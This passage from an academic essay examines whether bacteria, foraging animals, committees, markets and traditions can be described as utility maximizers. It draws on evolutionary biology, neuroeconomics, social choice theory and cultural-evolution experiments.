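The rule "it tumbles less when the signal from its receptors has just improved" is about as short as "it wants aspartate" and predicts a single cell's behaviour more accurately. It also applies to methylaspartate, and it explains why the cell returns to its usual tumbling in a uniformly rich solution. Thinking about what a bacterium needs is more useful when the mechanism is unknown. A biologist who discovers a bacterium that lives on an unusual pollutant has good reason to test whether it swims towards that pollutant, before knowing anything about its receptors. The prediction relies on what selection tends to produce, not on the bacterium having a utility function.

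*E. coli* has more internal state than the thermostat. Its methyl groups record recent chemical concentrations, its receptors detect the current one, and the difference controls its flagella. But the cell is comparing only concentrations it has already encountered. It doesn't represent the places that running or tumbling would take it, so it can't compare those places.

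## Foraging animals and the maximization of fitness

A gray jay choosing between one raisin nearby and three farther away seems to compare places it hasn't reached yet, which a bacterium can't do. Biologists often describe such an animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring it can expect to leave. If the jay maximizes its fitness, it has a utility function over a physical outcome, even though nobody specified that function.

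This description can mean any of three things:

- Selection acts as if it were maximizing something, such as the average fitness of a population.
- Organisms act as if each were maximizing its own fitness.
- Organisms contain a utility function, in the sense that something inside them gives values to outcomes and compares them.

Paternotte (2020) distinguishes treating nature as the maximizer from treating individuals as maximizers, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose jays can either hide their own food or steal it. Two honest neighbours leave three offspring each, and two thieves leave one each. A thief with an honest neighbour leaves five, and the neighbour leaves none. A jay therefore leaves more offspring by stealing, whatever its neighbour does, so thieves take over. Each jay is then leaving as many offspring as it can given its neighbour's behaviour, but the average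 has fallen from three to one.

The success of stealing depends on how common it is. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar considers it implausible that selection maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness in cases like this. The claim about individuals is more likely to hold.

### Grafen's case for individuals

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify that claim mathematically. Darwin argued that inheritance and differences in reproduction can produce the appearance of design. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), Grafen represents inheritance and reproduction by equations for how gene frequencies change, and the appearance of design by an individual that picks the best of a set of options. If he can prove that the two descriptions match, a biologist can ignore the genes and ask which option would serve the animal best. He also thinks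 it is safer for biologists to use words like "selfish" and "conflict" with a proven analogy to justify them than to try in vain to avoid them.

Grafen later stated the match as a set of conditional "links" between selection and optimization. According to one link, if individuals score differently on the quantity they are supposed to maximize, every gene's frequency changes by the covariance between carrying the gene and scoring well. Genes whose carriers score above average therefore spread.

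Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept the links but deny that they show animals to be well designed. The links involve comparisons only among the available types of animal, which may be few. If no mutation can give a jay a better memory for its hiding places, the jay will keep forgetting them even though the links hold.

Inheritance can also keep the best type from taking over. Suppose the best foragers have one copy of each of two versions of a gene, and birds with two copies of either version forage equally badly. Only half the offspring of two good foragers will have one copy of each. Once the two versions are equally common, their frequencies stop changing, and half of every new generation still forages badly. Grafen treats such cases as exceptions. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows they are exceptional, since interactions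 between genes are common. If the evidence that they are rare is the success of research that assumes maximization, then the support for the assumption comes from that success rather than from the links.

The project has continued, but this gap remains. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the project to populations that fluctuate in size and contain different classes of individual, but it gives no explicit results about maximization.

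### When an organism has one goal

The philosopher Samir Okasha asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when biologists are entitled to describe organisms as agents, a practice he calls "agential thinking". Robert Wilson reports in a review of the book that Okasha defends the practice for organisms but thinks it often causes confusion when applied to selection itself.

Okasha's main condition is unity of purpose, which requires an organism's traits to have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants don't meet this condition because their mitochondria, which they inherit only from the mother, carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. This helps the mitochondrial genes, which pollen doesn't pass on, but it prevents the plant from fathering offspring. Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximizes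 fitness, so biologists have to defend it with evidence.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting aims and still count as agents, so a little conflict among a plant's genes shouldn't stop the plant from counting as one. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* goes further by requiring an agent to have several goals. On this view, if selection has already fixed how an animal responds to every situation, its behaviour is no more its own than a robot lawnmower's. An animal is an agent only when its inherited goals don't determine what to do and it has to decide for itself.

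The biologist Andy Gardner argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that Okasha asks the wrong question, and that the agent concept is justified by the predictions biologists can make with it. To say that a trait has an optimum, a biologist must have in mind an agent with a goal, but needn't believe that any animal has reached that optimum. The biologist can then predict, for example, how the best time to leave a berry bush changes with the distance to the next one, and compare species that live where bushes are dense with species that live where they are sparse.

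Gardner holds that the theory is meant to identify the agent and its goal. When relatives affect one another's reproduction, he takes the goal to be inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. There may be more than one way to choose the agent. For example, when a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can treat either the cell or the whole body as the maximizer and get the same prediction.

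This is a good defence of a research method, and it suits the economy question well. But it defends the claim that organisms act as if maximizing by weakening it, since an optimum can be useful in research even if the animal never reaches it. It also leaves open which quantity the animal would have to maximize, and that is hard to specify when outcomes depend on chance.

### The same gamble, shared and unshared

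In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) compared risks that affect each individual independently with risks that affect everyone at once. He found that selection favours more caution about shared risks, and that the resulting choices don't fit expected utility theory.

Suppose there are two types of bird, both of which reproduce without mating and live for one season. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. The gambling type leaves an average of 4 offspring in good conditions and 0.2 in bad. (An average of 0.2 means each bird has a one-in-five chance of leaving a single offspring.) The safe type leaves an average of 1.1 in either.

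If each gambler's luck is independent of the others', for example because only some happen to meet a hawk, then in a large population half the gamblers do well every year. Their numbers grow by a factor of (4 + 0.2)/2 = 2.1 per generation, and they quickly outnumber the safe type.

If the gamble's outcome depends on the weather, all the gamblers do well or badly together. Over ten years with five good and five bad seasons, the number of gamblers is multiplied by 4⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.33, while the number of the safe type is multiplied by about 2.6. The gamblers' long-run growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √(4 × 0.2) = √0.8, or about 0.89, so they die out.

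An individual gambler faces the same prospects either way. It has a 50% chance of 4 offspring, a 10% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of none. If u is a utility function over its own offspring, the gamble is worth

0.5u(4) + 0.1u(1) + 0.4u(0),

and the safe option is worth 0.9u(1) + 0.1u(2). Neither expression mentions whether the luck is shared. Whatever u is, it ranks the two options the same way in both cases, and selection ranks them in opposite ways.

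*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) takes an even stranger case from Robson. In one lottery, a single coin toss decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In the other, each individual tosses its own coin for 8.5 or 1. Any individual that wants offspring should prefer the first lottery, which is better on heads and equal on tails. But the first lottery's long-run growth factor is √(9 × 1) = 3 and the second's is 4.75, so selection favours individuals that choose the second, even though it looks worse.

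Some foragers are cautious for reasons other than shared luck. An animal may prefer five units of food for certain to an equal chance of one or nine because its ninth unit adds less to its reproduction than its second. A utility function over its own offspring explains this preference. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* warns that biologists often confuse such caution with a strategy that lowers the individual's expected number of offspring to protect its type.

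### What a larger outcome has to include

A utility function can rank the options correctly in both cases if its input is the average number of offspring that the whole type leaves in a given year. Let the utility be the natural logarithm of that average. With separate luck, gambling is worth log 2.1 = 0.74. With shared luck, it is worth ½ log 4 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.11. The safe option is worth log 1.1 = 0.10 in both cases, so it ranks below the gamble when luck is separate and above it when luck is shared.

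These outcomes belong to the type, but an individual bird does not choose on behalf of its type. Grafen therefore looks for a quantity that an individual could maximize, and proposes the individual's number of offspring as a share of the population. One offspring in a population of ten is 10% of the whole, while 1,000 in a population of a million are only 0.1%. So an animal should care most about years in which others do badly.

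Suppose a bird's utility is its own number of offspring divided by that year's population average. If all the birds that gamble have the same luck, a bird does better by choosing the option that the others don't. When all the others choose the safe option, the gamble is worth ½ × 4/1.1 + ½ × 0.2/1.1 = 1.91, and the safe option is worth 1. When all the others gamble, the safe option is worth ½ × 1.1/4 + ½ × 1.1/0.2 = 2.89, and the gamble is worth 1.

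This seems to conflict with the extinction of the gamblers, but the best type in this situation is one whose members gamble some of the time. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, derive the best share of gamblers, α. For these birds it satisfies

2.9/(1.1 + 2.9α) = 0.9/(1.1 − 0.9α),

which gives α of about 42%. At that share, gambling and playing safe are both worth exactly 1.

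| What members of the type do | Growth per generation, separate luck | Long-run growth per generation, shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| All gamble | 2.10 | 0.89 |
| All play safe | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 42% gamble | 1.52 | 1.29 |

Grafen's result assumes that if two strategies can arise by mutation, so can any random mixture of them. It also shows why variation in the number of an individual's own surviving offspring doesn't matter. In one of his examples, each season is equally likely to be wet or dry, and offspring suited to one kind of season die in the other. A parent that produces half of each kind does no better than one that tosses its own coin and produces only one kind. The number of survivors varies far more from parent to parent among the coin-tossers, but half of all their offspring still survive every season.

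So there is a utility function that makes the individual a maximizer, but Okasha points out that to use it, an animal would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring as well as its own, which is probably impossible for most organisms. He thinks evolution may instead produce animals that care about their own offspring, or about things like food and sex that lead to offspring. If so, we should expect some of their choices to violate expected utility theory.

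Heller and Nehama offer another solution. Selection could make some individuals bolder than others, so that about the right share of them gambles without any of them tracking how many others do. In the exact optimum, these individuals can't all have expected-utility preferences, because the one with median caution violates the independence axiom. But in their simulations, a population of ordinary expected-utility maximizers with evenly spread degrees of caution lost 0.14% of the best possible growth, compared with 2.1% for the best population of identical individuals. Each individual in the mixed population has a utility function, but its own fitness doesn't explain why it is bolder or more timid than its neighbour.

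Using long-run growth as the standard is also open to question. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* shows that minimizing the chance of extinction leads to similar but not identical choices.

### Why selection produces hunger

Animals can't sense their own fitness. Most of a jay's descendants will be born after its death, so it can't learn what to eat by seeing which meals lead to grandchildren. But selection can favour jays that respond usefully to things they can detect now. If birds that seek food when their reserves are low leave more offspring, the genes behind that response spread, and the birds don't need to know why it is useful.

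Hunger is a particularly good substitute for fitness because it changes with the animal's condition. A raisin improves a starving jay's chances of survival more than a full jay's, and hunger makes the starving jay try harder to get it. Like the internal signal that a bacterium regulates, hunger can control behaviour without the animal calculating how many offspring it will have.

We can find out what such a response is aimed at by separating it from what it usually leads to. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. A bird that maximized its fitness would stop if it had better information about the chick, but the warbler continues even when the chick is several times the warbler's size, which is ample evidence that the chick is not its own.

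Some substitutes are closer to fitness than sweetness is. Okasha notes that people care about their relatives' welfare, which makes them cooperate where a purely selfish person would not. This concern is still for particular people rather than for fitness, and someone can love an adopted child just as much. How close a substitute is to fitness depends on what an animal can recognize and how much its surroundings have changed since the response evolved.

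### Jays, bees and a slime mould

Animals that pursue things like food and safety might still choose consistently among them. Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*, tested this by putting raisins in tubes. The options were one raisin 28 centimetres into a tube, two at 42 centimetres and three at 56 centimetres, and each jay chose between two of these at a time. The jays preferred one raisin to two, and two to three. If their preferences were transitive, they would also have preferred one to three, but they didn't, and some preferred three.

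An animal would show a full cycle of preferences if it followed the simple rule of taking the nearer food unless the other tube had at least two more raisins. It would be comparing the options feature by feature, without ever giving either an overall value. Shafir (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*. Bees chose between pairs from four types of artificial flower that differed in depth and amount of nectar, and some bees' preferences were cyclic.

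Organisms without brains can also make inconsistent choices. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads towards food and avoids light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered it food of different concentrations in light and darkness. Its choices between pairs were transitive, and it had no clear preference between 5% oatmeal in the light and 3% oatmeal in the dark. But when they added a poor third option, 1% oatmeal in the dark, it chose the 3% oatmeal more than three times as often as the 5%, even though it rarely took the new option.

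Animals also violate the independence axiom. Okasha cites experiments in which rats did so in roughly the same pattern as people.

### Could the inconsistency be good for them?

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues reply that an animal that maximizes its food or fitness can still look inconsistent, because its choices depend on its reserves and on what it expects to find next. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models state-dependent choices. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that the options in front of an animal can also be evidence about the food it will find soon.

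This can produce a cycle like the jays'. Suppose one raisin takes a minute to collect, two take three minutes and three take five. In a rich area, a jay could find 0.6 raisins a minute elsewhere, so it should subtract 0.6 from an option's value for every minute the option takes. One raisin is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, two are worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and three are worth 3 − 3 = 0. In a poor area, where it could find only 0.4 a minute, one raisin is worth 0.6 and three are worth 1.

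Now suppose that one raisin beside three is a sign of a poor area, and the other pairs are signs of a rich one. A jay that collects as much food as possible will prefer one raisin to two, two to three, and three to one. A swindler couldn't use these pairs to run a money pump on the jay, because it would stop treating them as signs once it learned that they came from a swindler.

In one experiment, differences in the animals' state did explain an apparent inconsistency. In *State-dependent decisions cause apparent violations of rationality in animal choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that adding a poor option changed starlings' choices between two better ones. But experimenters have to teach animals about options by letting them eat, so birds in different experimental treatments may not be equally hungry. The effect appeared only when these differences in state were present.

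The reply would explain nothing if a biologist could invent a new state or prospect for every awkward choice. Like a utility function over whole histories, it would fit any behaviour. The starling experiment avoids this problem because an experimenter can control hunger separately from the options. We need not accept the same reply for Waite's jays until someone tests whether their cycle depends on their reserves or their prospects. If the cycle persists when both are held fixed, the rule about two extra raisins is the better explanation.

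### How consistent are people?

Experimenters can tell people the rules of an experiment, which foraging animals have to learn by eating. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions. Each time, they divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next.

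These choices can contradict each other. Suppose someone picks bundle A when B is cheaper, and later picks B when A is cheaper. No utility function that always values more money can fit both choices. Choi and colleagues measured how far they would have to shrink each participant's budgets to remove all such contradictions. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.881, which means budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average.

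Consistency scores varied widely. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even after controlling for income and education. This fits the idea that inconsistency costs people money, though the correlation doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer.

The test is lenient in one way, because it requires only that some utility function over pairs of payments fit the person's choices, not that the person maximize expected utility. Even after a perfect score, which would cover only choices about money in two accounts, we wouldn't know whether the same person's choices about food, friends and danger are consistent with one another.

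### Value signals in the brain

A monkey that will accept three drops of water in place of one drop of grape juice behaves as if grape juice were worth three times as much. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) looked for such values in the brain. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. They inferred the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices.

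Some cells became more active as the value of one of the offered juices rose. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and others to which juice it chose. The value signals didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. A utility function would need a common scale on which a brain can compare different goods, and these signals look very much like one.

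Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute that interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. Experimenters calculate a value from behaviour, then find cells whose activity rises and falls with it, but that activity could instead reflect one of the many other things that change along with value, such as how closely a monkey attends to an offer. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals usually learn directly what to do in a given situation, without first rating every option on a single scale. If so, inferring such a scale from the cells' activity would be an inscription error.

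Experiments that change these signals give stronger evidence that they affect choices than recordings do. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric currents through the region while monkeys considered their offers. Weak currents made the monkeys choose as if particular offers had become more valuable, and strong currents made their choices more erratic. This supports the view that the activity helps to produce the choice, although the brain could still be comparing options in some cruder way than on a single universal scale.

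More recent recordings suggest that any such scale is encoded across a population of cells. Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2023), in *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals in primate orbitofrontal cortex*, found that individual cells responded to the size and probability of rewards in very different ways, but that the cells' combined activity matched the values implied by the monkeys' choices. Hayden and Niv's objection still applies outside the laboratory. A monkey's brain may well be able to build a common scale for choosing between measured drops of two juices without using one to decide whether to groom a friend or flee from a leopard.

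### What a foraging animal compares

These animals' behaviour is directed at things such as raisins, sweetness, darkness and chicks in the nest. Some of these are physical outcomes in an everyday sense, and all are much more immediate to the animal than its number of descendants. Drinking saccharin or feeding a cuckoo chick does not increase an animal's fitness, so fitness itself cannot be the object of at least those responses.

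A single ranking fits many of their choices but not all. Some of the remaining inconsistency disappears if the ranking depends on hunger and prospects. The evidence from starlings shows that this dependence can be a real discovery and not just a way to save the theory, but it is still a conjecture for the jays and the slime mould.

Explaining behavior by fitness is most economical when a biologist doesn't know the mechanism or wants to compare species. For example, before anyone has studied how birds decide to store food, it can suggest why birds in cold places should store more. But knowing how hungry a jay is and which rule it uses to compare tubes is more useful for predicting what that jay will do this afternoon.

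Experiments on monkeys offer the best evidence so far for a mechanism that represents and compares outcomes. The monkeys' brain cells respond to juice the animals haven't yet tasted. These cells compare drinks, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a monkey's brain also compares numbers of descendants, let alone whole histories of the physical world.

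## Committees, markets and traditions: goals produced by culture

The monkeys' choices between juices suggest that a single brain can put different drinks on a common scale. When several people decide together, no brain does this for the whole group, yet people often describe the result as if one agent had chosen it. A reporter might write that the council wants a bridge, or that the market favours small cars. Committees, markets and traditions are products of culture, but they produce results in very different ways.

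### A council that votes in circles

Suppose a council has enough money for only one of a bridge, a school or a clinic. Ada ranks them bridge, school, clinic. Ben ranks them school, clinic, bridge. Cleo ranks them clinic, bridge, school. A majority prefers the bridge to the school (Ada and Cleo), the school to the clinic (Ada and Ben), and the clinic to the bridge (Ben and Cleo). The council's preferences are therefore cyclic even though each member's are transitive, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

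If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the outcome. A chair who starts with the bridge against the school gets the clinic, because the bridge beats the school and then loses to the clinic. Starting with the school against the clinic leads to the bridge, and starting with the clinic against the bridge leads to the school. An observer at one meeting might conclude that the council prefers the clinic, even though the choice came from the agenda.

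A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem completely. The philosophers List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set out a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It has four conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every member prefers A to B, the group must too.
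- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the members rank A and B.
- No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meeting all four conditions always produces a complete and transitive ranking.

### A court that contradicts itself

Committees also have to agree on facts. In an example List and Pettit take from legal scholarship, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

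| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that takes the majority view on every question contradicts itself. This is called the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit proved that it isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule accepts any combination of consistent judgments, treats all members alike, and settles every question the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. If the questions are connected like those in the table, no such rule always gives the group complete and consistent judgments.

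The court can avoid the dilemma by giving up the last condition. It can vote on the contract and the breach and then infer the verdict from the results. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

This helps explain why List and Pettit count well-organized groups as agents. They apply Dennett's intentional stance to groups, so a group counts as an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. A court that infers its verdicts from its findings can meet this standard, even though its verdict may differ from the one most of its members would give. A court that voted on every question separately might not, because its findings could contradict each other and nobody could tell which it would act on.

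This is a reasonable use of the word "agent", but it requires much less than a utility function. A court can rule consistently on who broke which contract without having preferences between gambles.

### What a group needs for a utility function

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what form a group's utility function would have to take. Suppose that every member's preferences obey the VNM axioms, and so do the group's. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that the group's utility function W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

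W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

If the group also prefers anything that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The theorem holds because a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If two gambles give every member the same expected utility, they must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of members' utilities. Mixing two gambles averages their lists and their values of W. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

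Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but Harsanyi's also uses the strength of each preference. Suppose the council members have the following utilities:

| | Bridge | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sum with double weight for Cleo | 18 | 16 | 25 |

The cycle has gone, but now the council needs weights. The VNM theorem leaves the unit of each member's utility arbitrary, so we could double all of Cleo's numbers without changing her preferences. This would have the same effect as doubling her weight, and the clinic would win instead of the school. The members' choices between gambles don't determine how to compare Ada's units with Cleo's.

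The members also have to agree about probabilities. Suppose the bridge is worth 1 to Ada if the town grows and −2 if it shrinks, and the reverse to Ben. Ada is 90% sure that the town will grow, and Ben is 90% sure that it will shrink, so each expects the bridge to be worth 0.7. But with equal weights, their utilities add up to −1 whether the town grows or shrinks. Both want the bridge, but their combined utility function wouldn't favour it at any probability of growth.

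Finally, the group has to obey the independence axiom, which it can violate if it cares about fairness. A council that is indifferent between giving a job to Ada's nephew and giving it to Ben's niece may still prefer to toss a coin, and no utility function over who gets the job can represent that preference.

### Two shoppers who don't add up to one

In a market, each person buys what they want at current prices, and total demand is the sum of these choices. If every shopper is consistent, we might expect total demand to look like the choices of a single consistent shopper.

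Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe a simple economy where this can fail. It has two people and two goods, and each person starts with the same amount of both goods. Suppose Pia and Abe each have a kilo of apples and a kilo of pears. Let u(x) = x − x²/3, so that each extra bit of a fruit is worth less than the last, and worth nothing by 1.5 kilos. Pia's utility is 0.1u(apples) + 0.9u(pears), and Abe's is 0.9u(apples) + 0.1u(pears). They can trade any amount at a shop where a kilo of apples always costs $1. They would then choose the following amounts:

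| | If pears cost $0.80 | If pears cost $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0.66 kg apples, 1.43 kg pears | 0.54 kg apples, 1.37 kg pears |
| Abe | 1.37 kg apples, 0.54 kg pears | 1.43 kg apples, 0.66 kg pears |
| Total | 2.03 kg apples, 1.97 kg pears | 1.97 kg apples, 2.03 kg pears |

The pair wants more pears when pears are expensive. When pears cost $0.80, their fruit is worth $3.60, and the total in the right-hand column would have cost $3.59. When pears cost $1.25, their fruit is worth $4.50, and the total in the left-hand column would have cost $4.49. Pia and Abe are each consistent, but as a pair they choose each basket when they could have had the other for less. The experiment on Dutch adults measured this kind of contradiction.

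This happens because a change in prices also moves income between them. Pia sells apples to buy pears, so cheaper pears make her richer. She already has nearly as many pears as she can enjoy, so she spends most of the gain on apples. Abe sells pears to buy apples, so cheaper pears make him poorer, and he cuts back mainly on pears.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consumers who each choose consistently can together produce almost any pattern of market demand. Debreu's version starts with a rule for how much of each good the market as a whole will buy or sell at given prices. The rule has to be continuous and depend only on relative prices, and the value of what the market buys must equal the value of what it sells. As long as no price is too close to zero, there is some group of ordinary consumers, with no more members than there are goods,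 whose total trades follow the rule exactly. Economists often summarize this result as "anything goes".

The theorem states only that such consumers could exist. Toda and Walsh note that it doesn't cover economies with certain limits on people's utility functions, or on how their tastes and possessions are related. Total demand behaves like one person's if everyone has the same tastes and would buy goods in the same proportions however rich they were. Tastes can differ if each person would still buy goods in the same proportions as they got richer, and if the share of the total supply they own is the same for every good, because price changes then can't move income between people.

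Families are another exception. According to *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024), a household that keeps redistributing its income to maximize its members' joint welfare behaves like a single consumer under mild assumptions. If Pia and Abe married and pooled their money this way, their contradiction would disappear, because their household would have something like Harsanyi's weighted sum, which the market lacks.

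Economists often model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" utility maximizer anyway. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and usually misleading, even if every real consumer maximizes utility. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, use a stricter definition, under which the representative's preferences must have the same structure as the population's. They find that such a representative exists only if people's utility functions have a very restrictive form. A government that used a representative consumer to predict how a pear tax would affect Pia and Abe could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

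### When utility functions leave the outcome open

Suppose the shop closes and Pia and Abe can trade only with each other. They must then trade at a price where Pia wants to buy exactly as many pears as Abe wants to sell. Three prices meet this condition, about 0.31, 1 and 3.25 kilos of apples per kilo of pears. Pia does best at the lowest price and Abe at the highest. Their possessions and utility functions don't determine which of the three they will use.

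The essay *Conceptual problems with utility functions* makes a more general argument of this kind using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The essay claims that asking what two perfectly rational players would do is meaningless, because many divisions are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other. Real people use their ideas of fairness to choose a division.

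The essay argues that including fairness in the players' utility functions changes the game, and that the new game may leave the outcome open again. It concludes that values are part of the process of deciding, not just a function that the process takes as given. On this view, being an agent means always having some further value to use when the existing ones don't settle what to do.

A commenter replied that the difficulty arises because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, and that it has nothing to do with utility functions. This is also the standard view in game theory, where a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and care only about money. If the second player would reject anything under $4, the first does best to offer $4, and the second does best to accept. These strategies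 form an equilibrium, and so do the ones with $1 or $9 in place of $4. Utility functions were not meant to explain how players arrive at one equilibrium rather than another, which is a separate part of game theory.

In this game, looking ahead greatly narrows the choice. Once the first player has offered a dollar, a second player who cares only about money wouldn't carry out a threat to reject it, because that would only lose the dollar. The first player can therefore offer a dollar or less. This undermines the claim that the question has no meaningful answer. But looking ahead doesn't narrow the choice this way in many other games, and the essay's author replied that players still have to act when there are several equilibria.

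The argument shows that knowing every player's utility function may not be enough to predict what they will do together, but it doesn't show that the players lack utility functions. The extra information needed to predict their behavior may be a convention rather than another value. Drivers who want only to avoid a collision can all keep left or all keep right. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967 without any change in what drivers wanted from the roads.

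### A wheel that improved without being understood

Traditions pass on techniques as well as conventions. A good hunting bow is so complicated that some anthropologists doubt anyone could have designed it by reasoning alone. They think each generation kept the small improvements it happened to find, often without knowing why they worked. In 2019 Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether this is possible.

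In an experiment, university students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track about a metre long as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and the students could put one weight on each spoke at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel turns more easily when its weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and slightly forward. The best wheel is a compromise between these two effects.

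The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and every student after the first could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned money based on the speed of their own wheels and of the next student's first two wheels. After finishing, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

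In 14 of these chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. That cut the time to roll a metre from about 29 seconds to 25 and closed over 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The students' understanding didn't improve. The first student in each chain averaged 4.60 correct predictions out of ten and the fifth averaged 4.47, compared with about 3.3 for random guessing.

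In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of what makes the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Many theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited one of these mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They understood that factor better than students without a theory, but the other one less well. By the last generation, students with inherited theories had a slightly better understanding overall.

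The students seem to have had some useful intuitions, since they tended to put the centre of mass at the axle or in the upper front part of the wheel. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History praises the experiment but warns that imperfect understanding is still understanding, noting that the students avoided changes that would have made both factors worse. The experiment therefore shows that a technique can improve without people's understanding of it improving, but not that they could have improved it with no understanding at all.

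The faster wheels served the goals of the students, who wanted money, and the experimenters, who had decided to pay for speed. If the experimenters had paid for slowness, the chains would presumably have produced slow wheels, so we don't need to give the chains a goal of their own.

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets a single rate of pay. Hunters keep the bows that kill more deer, so bows improve in ways that serve the hunters' goals. But people may also copy a technique because it is easy to learn or because someone they admire uses it. The carpenter's custom of setting out food for her ancestors may last for generations, even though the ancestors no longer exist to be pleased by it. To find out what a tradition tends to produce, we would have to separate these influences, for example by giving people a choice between a useful technique and a prestigious one. As with natural selection,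 there may be no single quantity that the tradition maximizes.

### Coalitions at every scale

If a council can be an agent made of people, perhaps a person is an agent made of smaller ones. In 2025 Richard Ngo proposed a theory, meant to apply at every scale, in which agents are coalitions of smaller agents with their own goals. He considers Harsanyi's weighted sum too inflexible a way to combine those goals, and is more interested in incentive-compatible procedures, in which no member can gain by misrepresenting what it wants.

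With equal weights and honest reports, the council picks the school, with a total of 16, and Cleo gets her worst outcome. If she claims that the bridge is worth 9 to her instead of 4, the bridge wins with 19. She prefers the bridge to the school, so she gains by exaggerating. A group can therefore have a good formula for its utility function and still not maximize the sum of its members' actual utilities.

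The philosopher Rovane (2014) had already defended a similar view of persons. She argues that List and Pettit can't consistently accept groups as real agents while treating individual humans as natural persons. In her view, rational unity is always a product of effort and will, and it can arise in a group, in a whole human life or in only part of one person.

A coalition that wastes nothing may still not behave as if it had a single utility function. Suppose the council can choose any gamble among its projects, and picks one that it couldn't improve for one member without making another worse off. That choice maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the weights that fit one decision may not fit the next. If the council alternates between Ada's favourite project and Ben's, it acts as if it kept changing the weights. A contract like the one Wentworth and Lorell proposed for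 subagents might fix the weights in advance, if the members could enforce it.

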